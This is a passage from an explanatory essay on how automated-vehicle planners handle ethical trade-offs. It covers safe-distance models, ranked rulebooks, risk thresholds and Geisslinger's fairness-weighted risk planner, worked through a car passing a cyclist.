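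They were motivated partly by distrust of mileage as evidence of safety. They estimated that showing a car causes no more than one death per billion hours would take about 30 billion miles of driving, and that those miles would have to be driven again after every change to the planning software. Waymo's 271 million driverless miles are less than a hundredth of that.

The rule against hitting anyone from behind becomes a minimum following distance:

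d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)² / 2b − u² / 2B

Here v is the car's speed and u is the speed of the vehicle in front. The car takes time t to respond and might still accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the vehicle in front brakes at no more than B. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the following car takes 0.5 seconds to respond. It might accelerate at 2 m/s² during that time and then brake at 4 m/s², while the lead car might brake at 8 m/s². The following car would then cover 10.25 metres before braking and 55.1 metres while braking, and the lead car would stop in 25 metres. The minimum distance between them is therefore about 40.4 metres, or roughly a two-second gap.

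If the gap falls below this minimum, the car must respond within time t and then brake at b or harder until the distance is safe again. A stationary car must not set off while the gap is too small. The proof that this works considers the worst case, in which the gap is smallest either at the start or once both cars have stopped. A car that starts with at least the minimum distance still has room at the end, and the same reasoning applies to each later dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a computer-checked proof that the model prevents collisions along the direction of the lane.

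The guarantee holds only if its assumptions are correct. If the lead car brakes harder than 8 m/s², the following car may hit it. Assuming that the lead car could stop instantly would cover this case, but it would raise the minimum distance to 65.4 metres, and other drivers would keep moving into the space. Assuming that the lead car brakes no harder than 4 m/s² would cut the distance to 15.4 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because they determine what drivers may assume about one another.

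*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, to interpret the model as an obligation to avoid aggressive driving and a permission to drive assertively. Different societies will draw the line between assertive and aggressive driving differently.

When the car is behind a cyclist, the model permits any trajectory that keeps the required distances, regardless of whether it saves the passenger 20 seconds or makes the cyclist nervous, so the planner needs another criterion to choose among them. The model does restrict the wide pass by setting a minimum distance between vehicles moving towards each other. That distance is about 149 metres if both cars travel at 20 metres per second, the overtaking car brakes at 4 m/s² and the oncoming one brakes at 3 m/s².

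The model is also of limited help once an assumption has failed. Suppose the car and the cyclist are both moving at 6 metres per second. With the same settings as before, the minimum following distance is 7.1 metres. But a cyclist who falls may stop almost at once, and the car would then need up to 9.4 metres. A car 8 metres behind has met its duty and may still hit her. Swerving could save her, and the fifth rule requires the car to swerve if doing so causes no other crash. In the worked emergency, swerving carries a 1 per cent chance of a collision with the oncoming driver, and the wording of the rule does not settle whether that chance is low enough for the requirement to apply.

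### Ranked rules

Another way to handle conflicts between duties is to rank them in advance in a lexicographic order, where a lower rule matters only if the options tie on every higher one. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a car that comes up behind a broken-down vehicle. The rule against collisions ranks highest, so the trajectory that hits something comes last. Returning to the lane ranks above progress, so a trajectory that returns is preferred to the one that gets furthest along the road but never returns, even though it makes slightly less progress.

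The standard method computes such a choice one rule at a time. The planner keeps only the trajectories that violate the top rule least, then keeps those among them that violate the next rule least, and so on down the list. Solving a separate optimisation problem for each rule takes time. Halder and colleagues speed this up by rounding each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combining the levels into a single number, although a ranking cannot always be turned into a single cost function. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) describes an earlier planner that ranks road users rather than rules and reduces their collision risks in order of priority.

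To rank every rule against every other, engineers must decide whether, for example, leaving room for an obstacle matters more than staying in lane, even if nobody has a firm view. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) present a method they developed for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, which allows gaps in the ranking. A rulebook is a set of rules with whatever priorities people have settled. Two rules can have different ranks, the same rank or no ranking relative to each other.

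Each rule scores a trajectory by how badly it breaks the rule, with zero for full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds spent above the limit, or multiply them by the excess speed. A rule against hitting people might measure the kinetic energy that a crash transfers to human bodies, so a car that cannot avoid a collision still slows down as much as possible.

One trajectory is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. In an example from Censi and colleagues, a car approaches a stationary obstacle and has four options:

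- Trajectory A stops behind the obstacle.
- Trajectory B squeezes past within the lane, closer than the clearance rule allows.
- Trajectory C crosses the lane boundary and leaves enough room.
- Trajectory D does the same by a longer route.

The top rule is to avoid getting stuck. Clearance and lane-keeping rank equally below it, without either taking priority, and keeping the path short ranks last. B beats A because A gets stuck, which matters more than their only other difference, B's longer path. C beats D because it is shorter and they tie on everything else. C also beats A. But C breaks the lane rule and B breaks the clearance rule, and neither rule outranks the other, so the rulebook does not rank B against C. C would win if the designers later put clearance above lane-keeping, and B would win if they did the reverse.

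Censi and colleagues proved that designers can refine a rulebook in three ways without reversing any preference it already contains. They can set a priority between rules that had none, combine rules of equal rank, or add a rule at the bottom. A country could therefore publish a short rulebook and let cities or manufacturers fill in the details. Their company's software had about 15 rules in 2019. The researchers estimated that complete coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would need about 200 rules in about a dozen ranked groups, including a rule against frightening farm animals.

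### The worked case

Suppose one constraint sets a minimum distance from the cyclist and another forbids crossing the centre line. The first rules out the close pass and the second rules out the wide pass, so the car waits. With the original cost function, it would have made the close pass. A rulebook that ranks both rules above delay also makes the car wait, even if it does not rank them against each other, because waiting satisfies both.

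The car would stay behind the cyclist however long the wait. This is easy to defend for twenty seconds, but the car would also wait for half an hour, much like the simulated car stuck behind its obstacle. Designers who dislike this could soften the centre-line constraint. With a penalty of 20 for crossing, and the close pass still forbidden, the car makes the wide pass if it expects to wait more than 62 seconds. A penalty this low lets the car trade the duty against delay again, even though waiting would satisfy every constraint. Designers could instead rank progress first, as in the obstacle example. The car would then always pass, and the other two rules would again decide between a close and a wide pass.

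Both options in the emergency carry some risk of collision, so a strict ban on collisions does not determine which to choose. Under Gerdes and Thornton's ordered rules, the car swerves because this cuts the chance of hitting the cyclist from 2 per cent to 0.4 per cent, even though the total risk is higher.

The answer depends on what the top rule measures as well as on whom it protects:

| Top rule: minimise... | Brake | Swerve | Result |
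|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of hitting the cyclist | 2% | 0.4% | Swerve |
| Cyclist's risk (thousandths) | 10 | 2 | Swerve |
| Chance of a collision with the oncoming driver | 1% | 1% | Tie, so the next rule decides |
| Oncoming driver's risk (thousandths) | 1 | 6 | Brake |

A rule that counts collisions treats the two options as equal for the oncoming driver. His chance of a crash is 1 per cent either way, but a crash would cause him a harm of 0.6 if the car swerves and 0.1 if it brakes. Gerdes and Thornton left severity out because cars cannot estimate it well, but here it is the main reason not to swerve. Even if they ranked vehicles above cyclists, the options would tie on the vehicle rule, so the cyclist rule would decide and the car would still swerve.

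A ranking can also take fault into account. Censi and colleagues tested this in a scenario where two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was moving at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When the planner treated all collisions alike, it swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before the impact. When it prioritised avoiding collisions that would be its own fault over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle driving the wrong way.

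In the worked emergency, a fault-based ranking would probably make the car brake, because hitting the oncoming driver in his own lane would be the car's fault. The ranking would give no clear answer if the car had been following the cyclist too closely, because hitting her would then also be the car's fault.

### Tests of rule-ranked planners

Hajieghrary and colleagues tested a planner that ranked safety rules first, followed by traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. The planner enforced this order using slack variables with penalty weights of 100 million, 100,000, 100 and 1. They ran it on 150 simulated scenarios, built from recordings of real traffic and chosen for their complexity. It complied with the safety and regulatory rules 93.6 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for a replay of the human driver's recorded trajectory and about 91.5 and 91.8 per cent for two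 other planners.

The researchers repeated the test without the ranking. With all four weights set to 10,000, the gap between the planner and the human driver grew from 0.04 to 0.91 percentage points. Raising the weights to 100 million widened the gap to 1.03 points. The ranking therefore helped in a way that heavier penalties alone did not, but the gain was less than one percentage point, and the simulated car had perfect information about its surroundings.

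Some weak spots do not show in the averages. The road boundary was one of the planner's top-ranked rules, but the planner stayed on the drivable surface 97.9 per cent of the time, compared with 100 per cent for the human driver. It kept the required distance from cyclists 98.9 per cent of the time, close to the human driver's 99.3 per cent. Both cyclist figures are inflated because moments with no cyclist nearby count as compliance.

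This planner also does not follow a strict ranking, as Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge. With squared penalties, going one centimetre beyond the permitted road margin carries the same penalty as exceeding the speed limit by 0.32 metres per second, or just over 1 km/h. The planner would therefore sometimes break a safety rule slightly to avoid a larger breach of a traffic rule. In the test, it relaxed its collision rule on 2.5 per cent of time steps. Relaxing the rule rarely means a crash, because the rule includes a three-metre buffer.

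In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) tested whether people agree with a ranking of rules. They wrote 19 rules, with those on collisions involving vulnerable road users at the top, and applied them to an existing set of 92 scenarios in which people had compared pairs of trajectories. The rulebook picked the trajectory that most people preferred in 80.9 per cent of pairs. This is close to the limit for any fixed set of rules, since a typical participant agreed with the majority only about 84 per cent of the time.

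They also used the rules to look for failures in two simulated drivers, one with hand-written rules and one trained by reinforcement learning. In ordinary scenarios with a pedestrian, the hand-written driver broke at least one rule in 86 per cent of runs and the trained driver in 98 per cent. Although the test searched for situations that would cause trouble, and the rules include minor matters such as keeping to the centre of the lane, a planner that treated all 19 rules as hard constraints would probably often have no eligible trajectory.

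### Tiny differences

A strict ranking can greatly increase the risk to some people in order to reduce another person's risk very slightly. Suppose that braking in the emergency exposed the cyclist to a risk of 2.001 thousandths instead of 10, while swerving still exposed her to 2. A car programmed to minimise her risk first would still swerve. This would reduce her risk by one millionth and add five thousandths each to the risks of the passenger and the oncoming driver, a total increase 10,000 times as large as her benefit. A difference of one millionth is well within the error of any prediction.

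Estimated risks have many decimal places, so two trajectories hardly ever tie exactly under the top-ranked rule. That rule would therefore settle nearly every choice, and the rules below it would rarely have any effect.

Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, responds to both problems with a threshold for each rule. A trajectory's score is the amount by which its risk exceeds the threshold, or zero if it does not:

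score = max(risk − threshold, 0)

With a threshold of 3 thousandths for the cyclist, braking at 2.001 and swerving at 2 both score zero, so the next rule decides. If that rule protects the oncoming driver from risk, the car brakes. With the original figures, braking scores 7 and swerving scores zero, so the car still swerves. Both answers seem sensible. The rounding that Halder and colleagues use has a similar effect, because slightly different values usually round to the same level.

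Designers can also choose whether each rule measures risk by the average outcome, the worst outcome, or the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, which gives more weight to rare but severe crashes than the overall average does. Wongpiromsarn proves that the resulting preferences are never circular, with A better than B, B better than C and C better than A.

Thresholds make the problem rarer, but they don't remove it. If the cyclist's risk were 3.001 thousandths with braking and 3 thousandths with swerving, the car would swerve to reduce her risk by one millionth, as before. A defender can reply that all limits have a sharp cutoff and that speed limits are useful anyway, but drivers don't usually have to endanger a third person to avoid slightly exceeding a speed limit. A threshold also removes the cyclist's priority for any risk below it, so whoever sets the number decides how much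 danger she has to accept before her safety comes first.

### Conflicts that a ranking leaves open

Ranking helps when a rule about cyclists conflicts with one about lane markings, but not when two cyclists are in danger and the car can avoid only one. The top rule then needs a way to compare harm to one person with harm to another. If the comparison adds up collisions or kinetic energy, the car minimises total harm within that rank. Rules of equal rank raise the same issue. Censi and colleagues let designers combine such rules in a weighted sum, and in one of their tests, changing a weight changed the car's path during a lane change near a junction.

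Leaving two rules unranked avoids weighing one against the other, but the car must still choose a trajectory. Censi and colleagues regard this as useful freedom for manufacturers when nobody minds which trajectory the car takes. Leaving the rules unranked is harder to defend when each trajectory endangers a different person.

A ranking of outcomes also differs from a duty, however its rules are ordered. Suppose two cyclists fall in front of the car, and it can miss them only by mounting the pavement and hitting a third, who is standing there safely. If the top rule is to minimise collisions with cyclists, the car should hit the third. Someone who believes in a duty not to cause harm would say the car must not do that, even to save two people. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety is closer to this view, since it requires the car to avoid a crash only when it can do so without causing another.

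### Who sets the order

Different moral theories produce different rankings. *Ethical decision system for autonomous vehicles in unavoidable accident scenarios* (Millan Blanquel, 2021) uses five theories to rank eight concerns about harm to the car's occupants and to others, and simulates a car following each ranking. In one scenario, all five versions of the car turned left. In another, the utilitarian version, which aims to minimise overall harm, went straight on and hit a pedestrian. The version based on Immanuel Kant's ethics turned left because that was the only way to avoid the pedestrians. The altruistic version also turned left, although this was more dangerous for its passengers.

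The simulated system let users choose among these theories within legal limits. Censi and colleagues want the most important priorities, those on safety and liability, set by national or international rules after public debate, rather than by individuals or companies. Manufacturers would be free to decide the rest. The only priority they consider beyond dispute is that human safety comes first.

A regulator would need to simplify the task of ranking rules. Chang and colleagues note that 19 rules allow more than 10³⁵ possible rankings, including partial ones. They sort the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road rules and passenger comfort. These groups have 5,040 possible strict orders.

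No single order suited every situation in the tests. Adjusting the order for each scenario raised agreement with people's preferences from about 81 to 86 per cent, though some of that gain may come from fitting the rankings to the same answers used to test them. In one scenario, several pedestrians walked close to the car. The standard ranking favoured changing lanes to give them more room, but most people wanted the car to hold its course, because the pedestrians had caused the problem and a sudden manoeuvre would be hard to anticipate.

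The wording of the rules matters too. Chang and colleagues first required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road, then only its centre point. This changed the preferred trajectory in 69 pairs, although the order of the rules stayed the same. A regulator that fixed the order but left the definitions to manufacturers would still let them decide some of these cases.

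## Fair shares of risk

Ranked rules matter most when a car is about to break one, but the car also divides risk among the people around it during the rest of the journey. *An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) describes an automated car driving between a lorry on its left and a cyclist on its right. Moving right raises the cyclist's risk, while moving left raises the risk to the car's own passengers, who would fare worse than the lorry driver in a collision. The car may break no rule in either position, and a crash is unlikely in both. But if a whole fleet drives ten centimetres further to the right, slightly more cyclists and slightly fewer passengers will probably be hurt over the years.

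Some researchers and policy advisers think the central question about automated driving is who bears how much risk in ordinary traffic. They also care about the total risk, but one group can bear most of it even when the total is low.

### The European recommendations

*Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues, 2020) sets out this view, and two of its 20 recommendations concern the division of risk. It is the report of a group of 14 independent experts that the European Commission set up to advise on driverless mobility. The group's chairman, Jean-François Bonnefon, had earlier led the surveys on whether people would buy a harm-minimising car.

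Recommendation 5 is to redress inequalities in vulnerability. Automated vehicles may have to behave differently around pedestrians and cyclists to give them the same level of protection as other road users, and the vehicles should adapt to these people rather than the other way round. Recommendation 6 deals with unavoidable crashes, where the experts thought it might be impossible to regulate exactly what a car does. They would accept its behaviour as ethical if it "emerges organically from a continuous statistical distribution of risk" as the car pursues safer roads and equality between categories of road users. The principles that determine how much room the car gives a cyclist on a quiet road then also determine what it does if she falls, so a crash needs no separate moral program.

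"The same level of protection" can mean an equal percentage cut in risk or an equal remaining risk. Suppose cyclists face ten times a car passenger's risk per kilometre. If automated cars cut both risks by 80 per cent, cyclists still face ten times the passengers' risk. To bring cyclists down to the passengers' new level, the cars would have to cut cyclists' risk by 98 per cent. The word "redress" suggests more than an equal percentage cut, though the recommendation gives no figure. The expert group also set a minimum requirement that automated vehicles must not increase the risk of harm to road users compared with manual driving.

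The recommendation is about categories of people and long-run statistics, but an engineer following it has to write software that assesses one trajectory at a time, for the few people nearby.

### From dilemmas to a list of risks

Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Driving Ethics*, make the philosophical case for calculating each person's risk and judging how a trajectory distributes it. They point out that the deaths in a trolley problem are certain, that there are only two options, and that nobody explains how the people got onto the tracks. A car has to work with probabilities and choose from a continuous range of paths. Strict rules ignore those probabilities, so a car may do something dangerous just to comply with a rule. Minimising total harm takes them into account, but raises the question of whether a car may make one person worse off so that others gain more.

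In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Geisslinger and colleagues built this into the planner that sorts candidate trajectories into four levels and scores only those on the highest level available. To create the candidates, the planner combines several sideways positions with several target speeds two seconds ahead, and draws a smooth curve from the car's present position to each combination. It then calculates a risk for every road user under each candidate, as in the rows of the worked case's tables.

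Vulnerability enters these lists through the estimate of harm:

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv − c_area))

Δv is the person's change in velocity, and the three constants come from the crash records, with c_area depending on where the impact occurs. As Δv grows, harm rises along an S-shaped curve towards 1. The curve is higher for vulnerable road users, so a cyclist's risk is greater than a driver's at the same Δv and chance of collision. The planner therefore leaves cyclists more room without a special rule for them.

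The crash records made an impact on the driver's side look worse than one on the passenger's side, because the driver's seat is always occupied and the passenger's seat is often empty. The researchers corrected this bias by treating the two sides alike. They could not correct for the number of people in a vehicle, which the car's sensors do not detect, so a full bus counts as one road user, just as a cyclist does.

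### A ceiling on risk

The maximum acceptable risk separates the top two of the planner's four levels, so the planner can choose a trajectory that exceeds this maximum only if no other trajectory stays within it.

Geisslinger shows the effect with a car behind a slow scooter on a country road, with lorries coming the other way. Without a risk ceiling, the car overtakes, because the penalty for driving below its target speed outweighs the risk. With a ceiling of one in ten million, it stays behind the scooter, even though it has no rule about scooters or safe gaps. The planner must look far enough ahead, because if it looked only one second ahead, it could not assess the overtaking manoeuvre properly and might drive into unforeseen danger.

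In the worked case, a ceiling of 8 millionths per person rules out the close pass, which exposes the cyclist to a risk of 10 millionths. Waiting then beats the wide pass, with a total of 13 against 14. The ceiling works much like the constraint on passing distance, except that it limits the risk directly. The car still weighs the options under the ceiling as before, so it makes the wide pass if the expected wait is more than 22 seconds. A ceiling of 5 millionths would rule out the wide pass as well, and the car would wait as long as necessary.

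This ceiling protects the cyclist because it applies to each person separately. A ceiling of 13 millionths on everybody's combined risk would permit the close pass, which totals 12, and forbid the wide pass, which totals 14. It would protect the public from manoeuvres that are dangerous overall, but it would not limit how much of the risk falls on the cyclist.

A ceiling on each trajectory also does not limit how often someone bears the risk. If 50 cars pass a cyclist on her way to work and each exposes her to a risk of 7 millionths, she has borne a total of 350 millionths by the time she arrives, though no car has exceeded the ceiling. A regulator who cared about her share over a year would have to account for how many cars pass her, and no single planner has that information.

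Geisslinger and colleagues leave the risk ceiling to public debate, since it expresses how much risk a society will accept in return for mobility. They suggest today's human drivers as a starting point, but expect people to demand much more from machines. In the emergency, where the risks are a thousand times greater, every option exceeds any ceiling that would be sensible for ordinary driving, so the car must rely on its risk score.

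### The four terms of the risk score

The score has four terms. Below, R is a person's risk, H is the harm that person would suffer in a collision, and n is the number of road users.

- The total-risk term is the sum of all the risks divided by n. Geisslinger calls it the Bayes principle, and it is the harm-minimiser's criterion.
- The equality term is the average difference in risk between two road users. The planner subtracts one risk from the other for every possible pair, ignores the sign, adds up the results and divides by the number of pairs.
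- The maximin term is (largest H)^γ. It depends only on the worst injury that anyone would suffer in a collision, however unlikely the collision is.
- The responsibility term is the sum of r × R, where r runs from 0 to just under 1 and says how far a person is responsible for the danger. The planner subtracts this term, so a responsible person's risk counts for less.

Maximin comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who asked which rules people would choose for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", not knowing what position they would hold in it. He thought they would choose the rules under which the worst-off do best. In this planner, maximin needs the exponent γ because harms are usually far larger than risks. Without the exponent, a harm of 0.5 would far outweigh a risk of 0.01, but raising the harm to the tenth power reduces it to about 0.001.

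Geisslinger gives an example of how each of the first three terms can go wrong when used alone, with injuries rated on a scale where 1 is the worst possible. A planner that only minimised total risk would give one person a 50 per cent chance of an injury of 1, and another person no risk, to avoid giving both a 50 per cent chance of an injury of 0.6. A planner that considered only equality would choose a certain injury of 1 for two people over a 10 per cent chance of a slight injury for one of them. A planner that used only maximin would injure two people for certain, at 0.6 and 0.5, to avoid a 50 per cent chance that each suffers an injury of 1. He concludes that a planner needs a mixture of the terms.

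To decide who is responsible, the planner calculates the area each road user could physically and legally reach in the next few moments. If a possible collision lies outside a cyclist's area, she could get there only by breaking a traffic rule, so her r goes up. Motor vehicles always have a small r, because their mass and speed create most of the danger on the road. The researchers left the exact values open.

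The 2022 formula for this term is flawed because it divides the total risk by the number of road users, n, but subtracts the responsibility term undivided. With three road users and an r of 0.5 for the cyclist, each unit of her risk adds a third of a unit to the score and subtracts half a unit, so the car would lower its score by endangering her. Geisslinger divides both terms by n in his dissertation, so a responsible person's risk always adds to the score.

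With that correction, the small r for motor vehicles can determine which manoeuvre the car chooses in the emergency. If both cars have an r of 0.2, their occupants' risks count for four-fifths of their value, and braking and swerving have the same total, 11.6. A higher r makes the car swerve. This threshold is equivalent to weighting the cyclist's risk at 1.25 times everyone else's, so a designer can give cyclists priority through the responsibility term without setting an explicit weight for them.

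Dividing by the number of road users also means that people who are in no danger can change the car's choice. Suppose the penalty for delay in the everyday case is 0.4 a second, so that the car waits (waiting scores 11 and the close pass 12). Now add three people on the pavement who are in no danger. The risk part of every score halves and the penalty for delay stays the same, so the close pass scores 6 and waiting 9.5. The car now passes the cyclist closely, although her danger has not changed. A ceiling on each person's risk would prevent this particular result.

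### The terms applied to the emergency

In the everyday case, waiting has the lowest total risk, the smallest differences and the lowest maximum risk. In the emergency, no single manoeuvre is best on all three terms. The figures below are in thousandths, with equal weights and no responsibility term.

| Term | Brake | Swerve | Lower cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk, divided by 3 | 4.0 | 4.7 | Brake |
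| Equality | 6.0 | 2.7 | Swerve |
| Maximin with exponent 10 | 1.0 | 6.0 | Brake |
| Maximin with exponent 20 | 0.001 | 0.04 | Brake |
| All three, exponent 10 | 11.0 | 13.4 | Brake |
| All three, exponent 20 | 10.0 | 7.4 | Swerve |

Whether the car brakes or swerves depends on the exponent γ. When γ is 10, the maximin term is large enough to outweigh equality, and the car brakes. When γ is 20, the maximin term is almost zero, and the car swerves. The change comes between 11 and 12. Nobody has a moral conviction about whether γ should be 11 or 12, and Geisslinger and colleagues require only that it be at least 1. In his dissertation, Geisslinger describes it as an empirical setting that brings the maximin term into a range similar to the other terms.

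Maximin looks at harm instead of risk, which also affects the choice of manoeuvre. The worst injury is 0.5 if the car brakes (the cyclist's) and 0.6 if it swerves (the passenger's or the oncoming driver's), so maximin on harm favours braking. The highest risk is 10 if the car brakes and 6 if it swerves, so maximin on risk favours swerving. Both versions are meant to protect the worst-off person, but who that is depends on whether we measure harm or risk. Maximin on risk seems closer to the idea of a fair share, because it counts how likely the cyclist is to be hit as well as how badly.

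The equality term has a more serious problem. Suppose the car could also swerve in a second way. The passenger and the oncoming driver would still be exposed to 6 thousandths each, but the cyclist would be exposed to 6 instead of 2. Nobody is safer, and the cyclist is three times as likely to be hit. The total-risk term rises from 4.7 to 6, but the equality term falls from 2.7 to zero, so with equal weights the planner chooses the worse manoeuvre. Philosophers call this levelling down. With three people, it can happen whenever equality has more than half the weight of total risk. Someone who objects that the cyclist bears ten of the twelve units of risk under braking wants the cyclist's share to fall, and has no reason to want it to rise when it is already low.

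These sums treat each person's risk as a single figure. Geisslinger notes that an automated car calculates its own risk from possible collisions with everybody, but other vehicles' risk only from collisions with itself, so its own total would always look too high. He therefore compares the risks from each possible collision separately. The levelling-down problem remains, because the term still rewards any reduction in a difference between risks.

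### A survey to set the weights

Geisslinger wanted the weights to come from the public, and so built an online survey. Participants answered nine questions about two strangers, each facing a possible injury with a given probability and severity. In the spirit of Rawls's veil of ignorance, participants did not know which of the two they might be. The questions did not mention cars.

In his sample question, option A gives person 1 an 80 per cent chance of an injury of 0.6 and leaves person 2 unharmed. Option B gives person 1 a 70 per cent chance of an injury of 0.4 and person 2 a 20 per cent chance of an injury of 1. The total risk is 0.48 either way. Option B shares it more equally (0.28 and 0.20, against 0.48 and 0), but option A avoids the worst injury. Anyone who chooses A gives maximin more weight than equality. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and nine answers leave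 a fairly small region of possible combinations.

Geisslinger excluded participants who had answered any question in under two seconds, which left 247 of the original 273. On average, they gave total risk a weight of 53.5 per cent, maximin 34.7 per cent and equality 11.7 per cent. For 80.6 per cent of participants, some set of weights fitted all nine answers, whereas random clicking would produce such a fit about 7 per cent of the time. A weighted sum of the three principles therefore describes these people's choices fairly well. They were mostly men, many of them German and in their twenties, whom he had reached through LinkedIn and the journal article.

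The answers behind the average differed widely. The weight on maximin varied by about 85 percentage points, and people split on the question that set maximin against total risk. Geisslinger accepts that an average is a compromise and not a consensus. To look for a consensus, he would ask people whether they could accept a proposed setting.

The weights may also have a different effect in the car. The sample question compares injuries on their ordinary scale, where 0.6 and 1 differ by 0.4. The planner first raises harm to the power γ, which shrinks the maximin term so much that a weight of 35 per cent may have almost no effect. In the emergency, the survey weights make the car brake if γ is 10, by 3.2 thousandths to 4.9, but swerve if γ is 20, by 2.81 to 2.84. Participants who cared about the worst injury would probably be surprised that the choice of exponent had cancelled their preference.

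The low weight on equality does have one good effect. Equality gets 11.7 per cent of the weight, well under half of the 53.5 per cent given to total risk, so with three people the planner would not raise anyone's risk just to make the risks more equal.

### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues first tested the planner with equal weights, in 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public collection of driving problems. Some scenarios come from recorded traffic, and others were built by hand to be dangerous. They compared the planner with a "selfish" one, which counted only its own car's risk, and a standard one, which did not account for risk. For each planner, they measured the 100 highest risks it created for each group of road users and the harm from simulated crashes.

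Both planners that considered risk exposed everyone to less of it than the standard planner did. High-end risks to the planner's own car were about the same under the fair planner as under the selfish one, but those to vulnerable road users were much lower under the fair planner. The crash results were less clear, as people outside the car suffered similar total harm under both. The researchers attributed this to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes.

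Geisslinger later repeated the test with the weights from his survey and ran planners that used a single term. The table shows the total harm from all crashes in the 2,000 scenarios, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible harm to one road user. The figures for other motorists are the harm to everyone outside the car minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

| Planner | Own car | Vulnerable road users | Other motorists | Total |
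|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (ignores risk) | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| Mixture with survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the mixture more than halved the harm to pedestrians and cyclists. Harm to these vulnerable road users fell by 1.91, while it rose by 1.07 for other motorists and by 0.51 for the automated car. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm from vulnerable road users to the automated car, though other motorists took on more of it. Whether that is fair to them is debatable, since they had not chosen to ride in an automated car but also bring a heavy vehicle onto the road.

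Nearly all of this gain comes from counting everybody's risk, and very little from the fairness terms. A planner that only minimises total risk does almost as well for vulnerable road users (1.58 against 1.50) and slightly better overall (14.90 against 15.21). With so few crashes, differences of this size could be due to chance. The result supports the harm-minimiser's reply that a car which counts a cyclist's broken leg as fully as a passenger's already protects cyclists, because they are the most easily injured.

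Equality has a larger effect when used alone. It cuts the harm to vulnerable road users by 0.69, to 0.89, the lowest figure in the table, but adds about 6 units of harm to everyone else. Maximin is meant to protect the people who would suffer most, but when it is used alone, vulnerable road users suffer more than three times as much harm as under the total-risk planner. Maximin ignores probability, so it will accept a likely injury of 0.5 to avoid a remote chance of one of 0.6.

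Geisslinger reads the German ethics commission on automated driving as allowing a program that minimises casualties if it reduces every individual's risk to the same extent, and he thinks his planner meets this condition. In his simulations, the mixture reduced harm to every group compared with the standard planner, but by 23 per cent for the automated car, 51 per cent for other motorists and 81 per cent for vulnerable road users. This is better described as a benefit for all, largest for those in most danger, than as an equal reduction in risk.

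Adding a ceiling reduced total harm more than changing the weights did. With the mixture, total harm fell from 15.21 without a ceiling to 14.13 with a ceiling of one in a thousand and 12.00 with one in 100,000, then rose to 12.73 with one in a million. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the other vehicles in the simulation, which follow fixed tracks and never react, so a car that slows down or stops to avoid risk may get hit from behind. The ceiling left the division of harm between the groups largely unchanged.

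The fixed tracks are also why neither test included the responsibility term. If nobody else can react, only the automated car can avoid a collision, so there is nothing to learn about sharing responsibility. The scenarios are also far more dangerous than normal traffic, and the harm to the automated car includes collisions with road edges and stationary objects, which the other vehicles cannot hit. The table is useful for comparing planners, but not for predicting injuries on real streets.

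Another reason to doubt the risk estimates is that they depend on the planner's prediction network, Wale-Net. Tolksdorf and colleagues used the same network and found that its predictions were often physically impossible and too confident about the first moments ahead. They replaced its predictions with those of a simple model that assumes constant speed and turn rate.

Geisslinger reports that the selfish planner and the mixture usually choose almost the same path, and that the difference shows only in the totals over many scenarios. In exceptional scenarios, though, the paths selected under total risk, equality and maximin are more than 15 metres apart after two seconds. He suggests collecting these scenarios as a test set, so that a regulator could examine a car's behaviour without seeing its code.

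### Kirchmair and Paulo's objection

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, which appeared in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, they argued that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that some of its principles may directly conflict in certain scenarios.

Maximin may well be out of context here. Rawls used it to choose the basic institutions of a society, once and for all, and part of his argument for ignoring probabilities was that people behind the veil of ignorance cannot know how likely they are to end up in any position. An automated car has already estimated the probabilities, and its planner uses them in two of its other terms. Leaving them out of the maximin term needs a different justification, and the simulated results for maximin alone suggest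 that there isn't a good one.

The principles can conflict. In the worked emergency, equality favours swerving, while total risk and maximin on harm favour braking. Conflict alone is a weak objection, because most people hold several moral principles that sometimes conflict. The way the planner resolves the conflict deserves more criticism. People who balance equality against total risk can usually say why one matters more in a given case, but the planner trades them off at a fixed rate that depends partly on an exponent engineers chose for numerical convenience.

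Geisslinger and his co-authors do not seem to have published a direct reply, but his dissertation, submitted in October 2023, contains a general defence. He argues that philosophers look for complete and consistent theories, whereas engineers try to improve on what exists, and he offers the planner as a first suggestion. This is a reasonable defence against a planner that ignores risk, since his clearly does better. It is a weaker defence of the mixture against a planner that minimises total risk, because that planner is simpler and did about as well in his simulations.

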